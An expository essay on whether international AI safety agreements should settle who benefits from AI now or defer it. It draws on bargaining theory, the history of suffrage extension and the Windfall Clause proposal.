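# Settling who benefits from advanced AI before or after its catastrophic risks are secured

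## The case for survival first, and the reply that later is too late

Governments and companies preparing for advanced AI must settle how people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and how to stop anyone from using such systems for mass killing. They must also settle who will own the systems, get the income from them and have a say in their use. A *safety agreement* is an agreement among states or companies to limit AI's catastrophic risks. A *distributive commitment* is a promise or rule about who will receive the wealth, access or power that AI brings.

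People who take both survival and distribution seriously disagree about which to settle first. Supporters of *deferral* want to secure survival and leave distribution for later, because they fear that a dispute over shares will wreck the agreement that keeps everyone alive. Supporters of *bundling* want the safety agreement to include distributive commitments, or want some parties to make those commitments a condition of signing. Critics of deferral fear that anyone without *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, will have nothing left to bargain with once the danger has passed.

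*Benefit-sharing* gives others money, technology or access, such as a yearly payment out of AI profits, without much changing who holds power. *Power-sharing* gives them capabilities or decision rights that do change it, such as a veto over the training of the next model. The two can overlap, since a payment that is large and irrevocable enough also buys power. A state that wants decision rights may well be offered money instead. When Cullen O'Keefe presented the Windfall Clause in 2019, a proposed promise by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits, he said that the project dealt with the benefits of AI and did not address who should control it.

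### The case for deferral

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the premise in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered the rule to altruists deciding where to put their effort, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, examines it as a guide to that decision.

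The argument for putting survival first also applies to treaties. People who survive under an unjust settlement can still contest it, but extinction rules out any distribution of benefits, including a fair one. So if haggling over shares lowers the chance of survival even modestly, it is probably not worth it, even for the people who wanted larger shares.

Another argument for deferral is that people who disagree about justice can still agree that they want to survive. A libertarian and a socialist will not agree on who should own a data centre, but both can support a ban on some dangerous kind of training run without giving up their views. The standard example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the chief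 executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a US congressman, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls this a historic coalition. The same people would probably not agree on a question of distribution such as a tax rate.

Nothing in the sentence concerns who should own AI or profit from it. It also proposes no remedy for the risk, and that was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. But signing required very little of the signatories and bound them to nothing, so their agreement is weak evidence that states would accept a treaty with real restrictions while leaving the division of the gains open.

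Drafters of treaty text have also chosen a narrow deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop AI development from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and the drafters want few parties so that the arrangement can respond quickly. They expect other states may join the council if they have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development".

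A further argument is that people will choose better later. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) proposes three stages. Humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It should then undertake a Long Reflection on what sort of future to want, and only after that work to bring it about. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with the passage in which Ord promises "room to breathe" once humanity is past the danger. Ord also thinks waiting would lose little, because the galaxies that recede beyond reach each year are only about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever have.

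Early decisions can be bad ones. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which on balance favours making some deals early, gives the example of Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were living through hyperinflation, knew little about equity markets, and sold almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with the wealth. The distribution was early and formally equal, but it still went wrong because the recipients could not judge what their vouchers were worth. Governments that sign away claims on an AI economy might be similarly unable to judge the value of those claims, because nobody has yet seen such an economy.

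Growth may also reduce the conflict over who benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a smaller fraction of a very large total can be worth more than the share a country could expect from winning a race. If leaders understood that, they might care more about reaching abundance safely and less about how it is divided.

The case for survival first assumes that nothing will settle who benefits before the risks are secured, and Ord's own account makes that doubtful. *What is existential security*, a summary of his argument with long extracts, includes his view that lasting safety will take "major changes to our norms and institutions", and institutions come with rules about who decides. The wait could also be long, and no one could write its end date into a treaty. Ord calculates that humanity would last another hundred centuries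 on average if it cut the risk to 1 per cent a century and held it there, so the risk has to keep falling.

Ord also counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so putting survival first already means preventing a permanent world tyranny. The remaining disagreement is about milder outcomes, such as a stable world in which two countries own nearly everything and treat everyone else tolerably. Under maxipok, the difference between that world and a fairer one doesn't count.

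*Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that bioterrorism carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and that a strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The safer option is therefore worse, but Maxipok recommends it anyway. The paper also argues that this century is at least as likely to fix some distribution of power more or less permanently as it is to end in extinction. This could happen through AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely, or through the settlement of other star systems, which their first owners could probably defend against anyone. The numbers in the example are invented, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent would still choose the safer option if it made the future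 5 per cent less valuable. But the example does show that whether survival should come first depends on how large the risk is and how much value would be lost by removing it.

### Four claims in the reply

Critics of deferral make an argument about bargaining. In the Forethought essay's sketch of a world without early deals, one major power eventually pulls ahead, "it's too late to negotiate", and the losers get nothing. As a case for bundling this needs four things to be true together:

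1. Parties without frontier AI have leverage now.
2. They will lose it.
3. Commitments that others make to them now would still bind afterwards.
4. Adding those commitments does not cost the safety agreement more than they are worth.

*Bargaining leverage* is what a party can grant, withhold or threaten to get better terms from others. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, formally models how leverage disappears. The two parties in the model are humanity and AI, so applying it to states requires some care, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it.

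In the model, the weaker side's leverage comes from supplying inputs the stronger side needs and from being able to do damage if talks fail. Both are expressed as fractions of what the stronger side could produce. If the stronger side does not care about the weaker one, the weaker side can stay as well off as it was before AI only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources it needs for that. Suppose it needs 20 per cent, supplies inputs worth 10 per cent of the other side's output, and could do damage worth 15 per cent. The total is 25 per cent, which is enough. If the other side's output then triples and it finds substitutes for most of those inputs, the inputs might be worth only 2 per cent and the same damage 5 per cent. The total of 7 per cent is no longer enough, even though the weaker side has not become any weaker in absolute terms.

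Who has leverage today is less obvious than the slogan "bargain now" suggests. Mohseni shows that a supplier can be needed and still have no leverage. If the stronger side can buy the same input from several identical suppliers, the suppliers bid the price down until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. To have leverage, a supplier must control a chokepoint or belong to a coalition that acts as one. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, controls a chokepoint, but a country that offers land for data centres does not, because dozens of others could offer the same.

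Most poor states have been in that second position for a long time. Shue observes in *Global environment and international inequality* that rich states could easily impose unequal terms because they rarely needed poor states' voluntary cooperation. Environmental damage changed that, because rich states needed poor states' help to protect the environment. Whether AI does the same depends on whose cooperation the safety agreement needs. If an unregulated project anywhere could endanger everyone, every state that could host one can bargain by withholding cooperation. But if two governments can shut down dangerous development by controlling chips, most other states have little to withhold even now, and the first claim fails for them.

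The second claim, that leverage will fade, seems to me strong where development continues and weak where it stops. If a safety agreement lets the leading projects continue under supervision, their lead can keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the first country to industrialise beyond Earth could turn a temporary technological lead into dominance without attacking anyone or even making anyone poorer. They add that other countries would be more likely to intervene, while they still could, if international law clearly forbade such a grab. A treaty that halts frontier development instead keeps the balance of power roughly where it is, and anyone whose continued cooperation the halt requires can raise distribution again later.

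Once the weaker side loses its leverage, it has only goodwill to rely on, but it may still get something. Voters in rich countries may want to help, and if the economy has grown a hundredfold, the help will cost them little. Mohseni grants a version of this point and rightly replies that growth makes the weaker side cheap to satisfy but gives the stronger side no reason to satisfy it if the stronger side does not care.

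An early agreement might also not hold. A deal that is good for both sides can fail because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This is called the commitment problem, and it is a difficulty for critics of deferral. They argue that the matter is urgent because the leader may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can override all rivals and break agreements without consequence. But a leader with that advantage could also break a deal signed today. The more confident critics are that bargaining later would be hopeless, the harder it is for them to explain why an early deal would survive.

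The argument depends on there being a situation in which the weaker party could no longer negotiate good terms but could still enforce terms it already has. Existing ownership, courts with real power over the leader, or constraints built into the AI systems themselves might make this possible. Mohseni thinks such commitment devices are most likely to work if people create them while they still have leverage, because the terms of the devices must themselves be bargained over. He also warns that a device must bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

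### When bundling is worth it

The last of the four claims is about a trade-off, which the rule below expresses as arithmetic. The rule is this reference's own, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Let A be the gain from a safety agreement and F the further gain from fair sharing. Let r be the chance that the world still gets fair sharing after deferral, and b the chance that the parties keep a bundled promise. Let q_s be the chance of reaching a safety-only agreement and q_b the chance of reaching a bundled one. Deferral is then worth q_s × (A + rF), and bundling is worth q_b × (A + bF). Bundling is better when

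q_b / q_s > (A + rF) / (A + bF)

The left side is the proportion of the original chance of agreement that remains after distributive terms are added. The right side is the smallest proportion that would still make adding them worthwhile.

If A = 100, F = 20, r = 0.25 and b = 0.75, the threshold is 105/115, or about 0.91. If a safety-only treaty had a 50 per cent chance, a bundled one would need a chance of more than about 46 per cent, so bundling could lower the chance by only about four percentage points and still be worthwhile. For someone who thinks fair sharing matters as much as safety, F = 100 and the threshold is 125/175, or about 0.71, so they would accept a fall from 50 per cent to about 36. As F grows, the threshold falls towards r/b, which is one third here, so even someone who cared about almost nothing except fairness would reject a bundled treaty that had less than a third of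 the safety-only treaty's chance.

The second and third claims matter because the result is quite sensitive to b and r. If F stays at 100 but the powerful will probably break their promises, so that b is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.96, and bundling is worthwhile only if it barely endangers the treaty. If promises and later goodwill are both fairly reliable, with b back at 0.75 and r at 0.6, the threshold is 0.91. Bundling is worthwhile when early promises are much more reliable than late generosity, but if the two are equally reliable, it is worthwhile only if it makes agreement more likely.

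Distributive terms might also make agreement more likely, although the arithmetic so far has treated them as a burden on the talks. A government that expects to lose from a safety-only treaty has a reason to stay out, and an offer of money or a vote can change its mind. If q_b is higher than q_s, bundling is the better choice for any b at least as large as r. Evidence from climate diplomacy points in both directions. Roberts and Parks, in a book on the talks between rich and poor countries, trace the deadlock to inequality, which left poor countries short of technical resources and bred mistrust. According to a Carnegie Council review, they conclude that rich countries would have to look beyond narrow reciprocity to win cooperation. But at the 2011 Durban climate conference, the United States would have refused to take part had the text referred to "equity". The final text did not mention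 it, although equity is a founding principle of the UN climate convention. The same clause can bring in one party and drive out another, so whether it helps depends on whose signature the treaty needs most.

The rule gives failed talks a value of zero, but negotiators who fail with a bundled draft might come back with a narrower one. That possibility favours trying the bundle first, though only if there is time for a second attempt. The rule also assumes that the safety provisions would survive a broken promise about money. A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for a share of the profits may see no reason to keep its side of the deal once the payments stop.

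### Fairness as a condition

Some people would reject this calculation because they think fairness shouldn't be traded against other goods. The philosopher Henry Shue is the best-known defender of this view in climate ethics. In *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, Shue (2015) writes that states must allocate the benefits and burdens of confronting climate change fairly, and he makes equity central to how they build a treaty. He argues that dismissing equity assumes an outdated privilege of nations to ignore the vital interests of people far away in space and time. In a 1992 paper, he had called justice unavoidable in climate politics. *The unavoidability of justice and order in international climate politics* takes up that argument and examines how far the results of the negotiations reflect it.

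Applied to AI, the view is that two powers may not impose terms on everyone else and justify them by their expected value. People who had no say in the deal, and who get nothing from it but their lives, have no duty to regard it as legitimate. The strict version seems hard to accept, because it would require a government to reject a treaty that saves its own citizens if the terms were unfair. A milder version rules out terms that are too unfair to ask of anyone and allows trade-offs among the rest. The inequality can still be used to choose among the agreements that remain.

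Even negotiators who reject the view that fairness is a condition have to account for it, because a government that holds this view will either refuse an unfair safety treaty or sign it and enforce it half-heartedly. Either response makes a safety-only agreement less likely to achieve its aims.

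## Why promises can fail when power shifts: the extension of the vote

If the parties defer the question of who benefits, those without frontier AI must rely on a promise that the others will deal with them fairly once the danger has passed. Political scientists have long asked whether such promises can be trusted, mostly to explain why wars happen. Economists later used their answer to explain why rich men in nineteenth-century Europe gave poor men the vote.

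### A deal that both sides want and neither can rely on

War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why leaders may still fail to reach one. One reason is that they may bluff about their strength. But even when each side understands the other perfectly, they can fail because of the commitment problem, which is that no court can hold a state that is growing stronger to the terms it accepted when it was weaker.

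Suppose two states divide 100 a year between them. The rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, but a 70 per cent chance from next year on. War destroys a tenth of everything and the winner takes the rest. Fighting today is therefore worth 54 a year to the declining state and 36 to the rising one, so both would be better off with a permanent split of 55 to 45. But next year the rising state could expect 63 a year from a war, so it will no longer settle for 45. The declining state can then expect at most 37 a year. If each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), fighting now is worth 540 in total to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 433, even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 in the first year. So the declining state attacks, although both states would do better under the permanent split.

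Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down if what one side could get by force grows in a single period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what the rising state could get by force grows by 207, after discounting, and avoiding war saves only 100. If its chance of winning had risen to 50 per cent instead of 70, the growth would have been 45 and a peaceful deal would have been possible. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its direction, because a state that gains power slowly can keep the peace by making concessions as it goes along.

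Fearon stresses that the declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 Russia's army was growing, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. Such a promise would have meant little, because a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

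Fearon also describes a way out, in which the rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength. It may want to do so because this can prevent an attack. European powers once shared power in this way through a practice called compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A yearly payment would not have solved the problem, since the stronger state could have stopped paying.

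### What a vote was worth to people who could rarely revolt

Powell found the same mechanism in a model of democratisation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why a ruling elite would give the vote to people likely to tax it.

In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In each period there is a probability q that the poor can revolt successfully, perhaps because of a lost war or a slump. In most periods a revolt would be hopeless, and the elite pays the poor nothing. A revolt would destroy part of the economy and leave the elite with nothing, so the elite wants to prevent it. It can tax itself and pay the poor a transfer while the threat lasts, or it can give them the vote, after which the majority sets the tax in every period. Either way, the transfer is limited, because people move their capital out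 of the taxable economy if the tax rate gets too high.

Suppose the ceiling is 10 a period, the discount factor is 0.9 and the poor could revolt today. If the elite keeps power, the poor get 10 now and another 10 only in those later periods when the threat returns. That is worth

10 × (1 + 0.9q / 0.1) = 10 + 90q

If the threat is permanent (q = 1), this comes to 100. If the threat returns in one period out of five (q = 0.2), the total is 28, and if it never returns, the total is today's 10. The vote is worth 100 whatever q is, because the majority can collect the 10 every period without threatening anyone. If the poor need at least 50 to stay calm, transfers are enough when q is above about 0.44, and below that the elite has to extend the vote.

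The elite may be sincere when it offers 10 a period forever, but the poor discount the offer because they know that whoever runs the country in ten years will have no reason to pay.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the better organised the poor are, the less likely they are to get the vote, because a recurring threat makes promises of money believable. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got Bismarck's welfare state but no real parliamentary democracy until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner. The case for demanding power instead of money is therefore strongest for people who have real leverage today but are unlikely to have it again. Critics of deferral say everyone without frontier AI is in that position.

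The elite could also try promising the vote itself, at the next crisis. If the poor believed that, then at q = 0.2 it would be worth about 74 to them to take 10 now and wait, and they would stay calm. But when the next crisis came, the elite would have the same reason to put the vote off again. A promise to share power later is still a promise. (Anyone who works with the formal game should read it together with the correction that Acemoglu and Robinson posted in 2018.)

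Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that nobody can take the vote back. They admit that coups happen, but argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is hard to shut them out again. France, a case in their own historical account, fits this argument poorly. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

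If the elite in the example has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling the vote in each period, and the poor get nothing afterwards, the vote is worth about 53 to the poor instead of 100. At 20 per cent it is worth about 36, less than the 50 needed to keep them calm. So the vote solves the commitment problem only if something makes it hard to revoke.

### Did fear of revolution extend the vote?

Some politicians of the time said so. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the British reform bill in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In Sweden, conservatives gave way on the vote in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia, Germany's collapse and mass protests at home. But politicians may say such things just to get a bill passed, and the same causes could have produced both the unrest at home and the reform.

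Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris should alarm the government in Copenhagen, but Danish politics did not cause it. They followed 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938 and measured what share of adult men, and later of all adults, could vote. One extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of just under two percentage points in that share. Because suffrage rules tend to persist, Aidt and Jensen estimated the long-run effect at about 33 points. They also found that one more revolution abroad raised the odds of a major reform in the same year by 108 per cent. In another version of the study, the figure is 75 per cent.

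The reforms cluster in 1848–50 and 1918–19. Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium all widened the vote around 1848 without a revolution of their own. Aidt and Jensen's 2014 article is more cautious than the working paper and calls the evidence "consistent with" the hypothesis. A later summary by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, reports a similar pattern in African transitions.

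In 1830 and 1831 farm labourers across southern England broke machines and burned ricks in the Swing riots. Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. Places with more riots nearby swung towards pro-reform candidates, and on the most conservative estimate the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain in seats. Riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so these places are unlikely to have favoured reform all along.

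But the rioters did not get the vote. The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, and the new voters were people with property. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such an extension does not work as a commitment to the poor, because they still cannot outvote the rich. The Whigs, Grey's party, expected the "respectable" classes to support them. The 1832 reform seems more like a deal that won over the middle class and left labourers without the vote. The reform of 1867 fits the model better, because it made working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

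Members of Parliament also had motives other than fear. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which reform won by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support influenced how members voted, as did self-interest, especially for members from counties that stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but unrest in the countryside had none. The rural riots seem instead to have influenced voters, who elected a much more reform-minded House a few weeks later.

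Other explanations start from competition within the elite. Politicians may extend the vote because they expect the new voters to be grateful. The usual example is Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative who carried the 1867 reform after helping to defeat a milder Liberal one. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his party lost the next election, and that the reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where Conservatives were weak, and by 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and fought over its details. That is plausible, though Disraeli may have expected the new voters' support and been wrong. Aidt and Jensen had no measure of rivalry inside each country's elite, so they could only argue that it did not cause revolutions abroad and therefore does not explain their result. Such rivalry may still have caused many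 reforms.

Changing values also mattered. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened revolution. They add that votes for women did little to redistribute from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist.

There is fairly good evidence that threats helped to extend the vote, but weaker evidence that the vote then worked as a commitment to redistribute. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and inequality fell after peaking around 1871. But Aidt and Jensen call the wider evidence mixed, and doubt that suffrage reform in western Europe caused a large and immediate growth in government. Poor people took decades to use the vote to get a share, and there may not be that much time if AI is advancing fast.

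### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), and Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), apply this reasoning to workers and citizens. They argue that states treat people well partly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI can supply all of this, governments and companies lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the means to make them do so. The phrase "intelligence curse" is modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect their populations.

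*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a version of the mechanism. A powerful country needs a strong economy, and a strong economy benefits from educated and fairly independent workers. Once those workers have enough power, they demand democracy and then a share. Cheap AI labour would remove much of the pressure on governments to meet these demands.

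Historical tests give that story only partial support. Aidt and Jensen found that income, urbanisation and schooling did little to explain when countries widened the vote, which weakens the idea that a modern economy produces democracy by itself. They warn, though, that it is hard to detect the effect of slow changes on sudden events. The evidence for the part about soldiers is somewhat stronger. War was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the share of people who could vote, although it did not significantly affect the timing of major reforms. The comparison with oil also has some support. When revolution threatens, governments that can live on oil or foreign aid tend to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those that depend on their citizens' work tend to provide more public goods and democratise.

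Workers' leverage depends on what they could stop by refusing to work and on how long it would take to replace them. Labour's share of national income, meaning the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, measures only what they receive. Air traffic controllers together earn far less than a country's millions of shop assistants, but a strike by them could do much more damage because it could close the country's airports in a morning. Labour's share can fall because chip makers' profits rise, even if a strike would hurt as much as before. It can also hold steady while leverage disappears, if the law or habit keeps people in jobs that machines could already do. A falling share is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it can't show whether people have lost the power to bargain.

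Citizens of democracies also already have the vote, unlike the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that existing democracies will last for at least a while after the economic reasons for them have gone, and says it is quite likely that voters would then tax the owners of AI heavily. People put up with great fortunes partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and they may be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". This argument has some merit, since politicians court pensioners, who do no paid work, and norms and laws outlive the conditions that produced them.

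But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed. The vote also depends on enforcement. To cancel an election today, a government needs soldiers, police, judges and clerks to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop it. If AI systems do those jobs and obey whoever controls them, far fewer people could refuse. The worked example represents this risk as the chance that the elite cancels the vote in any given period. The vote is worth about 92 out of a possible 100 when that chance is 1 per cent, and 36 when it is 20 per cent. Automation could raise the chance from 1 to 20 per cent without any change to the constitution.

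So whose orders AI systems follow matters at least as much as the tax rate. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that the White House could ask AI companies to make their models obey the government over the company when the two conflict, which it says would be easy to get now and might matter enormously later. This would protect elected governments against companies, but protecting voters against a government that no longer wanted elections would also require the systems to refuse some of the government's orders.

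People outside the leading AI countries are in a weaker position because they have no vote there to preserve. A Kenyan or a Bolivian has no say in how the United States or China taxes its AI companies, and the survival of American democracy would help them only as far as American voters chose to be generous.

The security of a promise to share AI's benefits depends on who, if anyone, would have to act for it to fail. A dividend that a legislature must renew every year fails if the legislature does nothing. Shares in an AI company are more secure because someone has to take them away, but a government or a controlling owner may be able to do that, which is a problem for public ownership proposals. A right to switch off a data centre, held by people who can physically do it, fails only if someone overpowers them or builds another data centre out of their reach. This right is also the hardest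 of the three to get, because the party being asked to grant it can see exactly what it would be giving up.

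## The Windfall Clause: a promise made before the profits exist

People find it easier to give up what they do not have yet, especially if they doubt they will ever get it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract based on this idea, in which AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The contract covers only distribution and includes no safety agreement, although according to a later model it might also make companies more careful.

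### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on private corporations, because those lead AI development, though they allow for other signatories such as universities or states. The company signs with a *distributor*, a body that will receive the money and pass it on. Each year the two compare the company's pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Profits above about 1 per cent of gross world product count as a windfall. The threshold is a percentage because a fixed dollar amount would include ordinary profits once the economy had grown enough. All profits count, so nobody has to work out which of them came from AI.

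The rate rises in brackets, as with income tax. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. The table uses that figure and the proposal's illustrative rates to show what one company would owe if it earned $300 billion or $3 trillion in a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed on $300 billion | Owed on $3 trillion |
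|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $1.7 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | – | $347.4 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | – | – |
| Total | | | $1.7 billion | $358.8 billion |

The company would give away about 0.6 per cent of its profits in the $300 billion year and 12 per cent in the $3 trillion year. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so the company always keeps more when it earns more. A typical large American company already gives roughly 1 per cent of its profits to charity, and the 20 per cent rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate.

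The 1 per cent bracket raises little money, but a company that has made small payments for years will struggle to persuade a court that it never took the contract seriously. The distributor also gets some practice while the sums are small.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company that would have owed anything. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 per cent of world output. At least one maker of chips for AI data centres, NVIDIA, has since passed the threshold of 0.1 per cent, which is $126 billion for a whole year. It reported operating income of $141 billion for the two quarters that ended in October 2026. (Operating income is close enough to pre-tax profit here.) At the pace of the latest quarter, it would earn $310 billion in a year and owe about $1.8 billion. The 20 per cent rate would start at four times that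 profit. Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, also slightly over 0.1 per cent of world output, though most of that came from advertising.

### Who would receive the money

The proposal leaves open how the money would be distributed, but suggests three options. A panel of experts could make grants to whatever does most for human welfare, and an outside party could sue if the panel misused the money. A fund could pay for AI projects that serve the UN's development goals. Or a "Windfall Trust" could hold the money with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. Divided equally, the $359 billion from a $3 trillion profit would be about $43 a person a year, which would help the very poor but would not replace anyone's wages in a rich country.

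A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust is preparing to receive a windfall, though a company still has to promise one. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which introduces a talk by Anna Yelizarova, says the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest first, then steadily raise the minimum income. Under that plan, the same $359 billion could give the poorest tenth of humanity about $430 each. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a safety net, open to everyone in the world, for people who lose their work to AI. The trust's newsletter, which Cheng edits, covers the economics of AI more broadly (Cheng, *Windfall Trust*).

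The clause shares benefits but not power, whoever receives the money. O’Keefe and colleagues consider a version in which the company pays in stock, but the stock would carry no votes.

### Why signing early is meant to be cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, at least in Delaware, a company's directors can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars despite their duties to shareholders. Many of the largest American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, and courts there usually leave business decisions to directors. No American court has struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges. Delaware judges do expect gifts to be reasonable, and they use the tax code's limit on deductions, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide.

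The payment on a $3 trillion profit would exceed that limit. But the argument is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5 billion, but that doesn't make the board's 2005 decision reckless.

To estimate the expected cost, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe about $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments are worth $65 billion today, so a 1 per cent chance of owing them has an expected cost of about $650 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. All figures are in 2010 dollars.

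The estimate depends heavily on how remote the windfall is. If the chance were 10 per cent and the payments began in ten years, the same promise would cost $170 billion. A company that expects the windfall therefore has a much stronger reason to refuse, and its directors have a weaker legal defence if they agree. Uncertainty about the winner also makes a company more willing to promise, because while several are in contention, each is more likely to see a rival pay than to pay itself. O’Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason.

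Even so, no AI company appears to have signed. The 2020 proposal names no signatory, and the nearest thing in practice was OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits. Companies may be reluctant because signing suggests that they expect to become enormous, which can look like a boast or a warning to regulators. Investors may also prefer a rival that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would keep capital coming in, but every funding round would add more investors who get paid before the public.

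### A model in which the promise slows the race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether companies racing to build very powerful AI would want to sign the clause. They added it to an older model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Each company in the model has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows it down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest company wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every company, and winning safely is worth 1. *Enmity*, written e, measures how much a company minds losing. If e is 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a company as its own.

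When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, capped at 1. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every company has promised to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. They may not care much for the causes that will receive it. Write d for how much they mind, so that with d = 0.4 a donated prize is worth 0.6 to them. The promise lowers enmity to

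e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

because the winner keeps less and the losers get some satisfaction from the donation. In the example, a pledge of 71 per cent brings enmity down from 0.5 to 0.2. That equals the lead, so the leader can now afford full safety. It gives away most of the prize and still does better, with an expected value of 0.71 instead of 0.40, because it no longer has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. The losers do better too.

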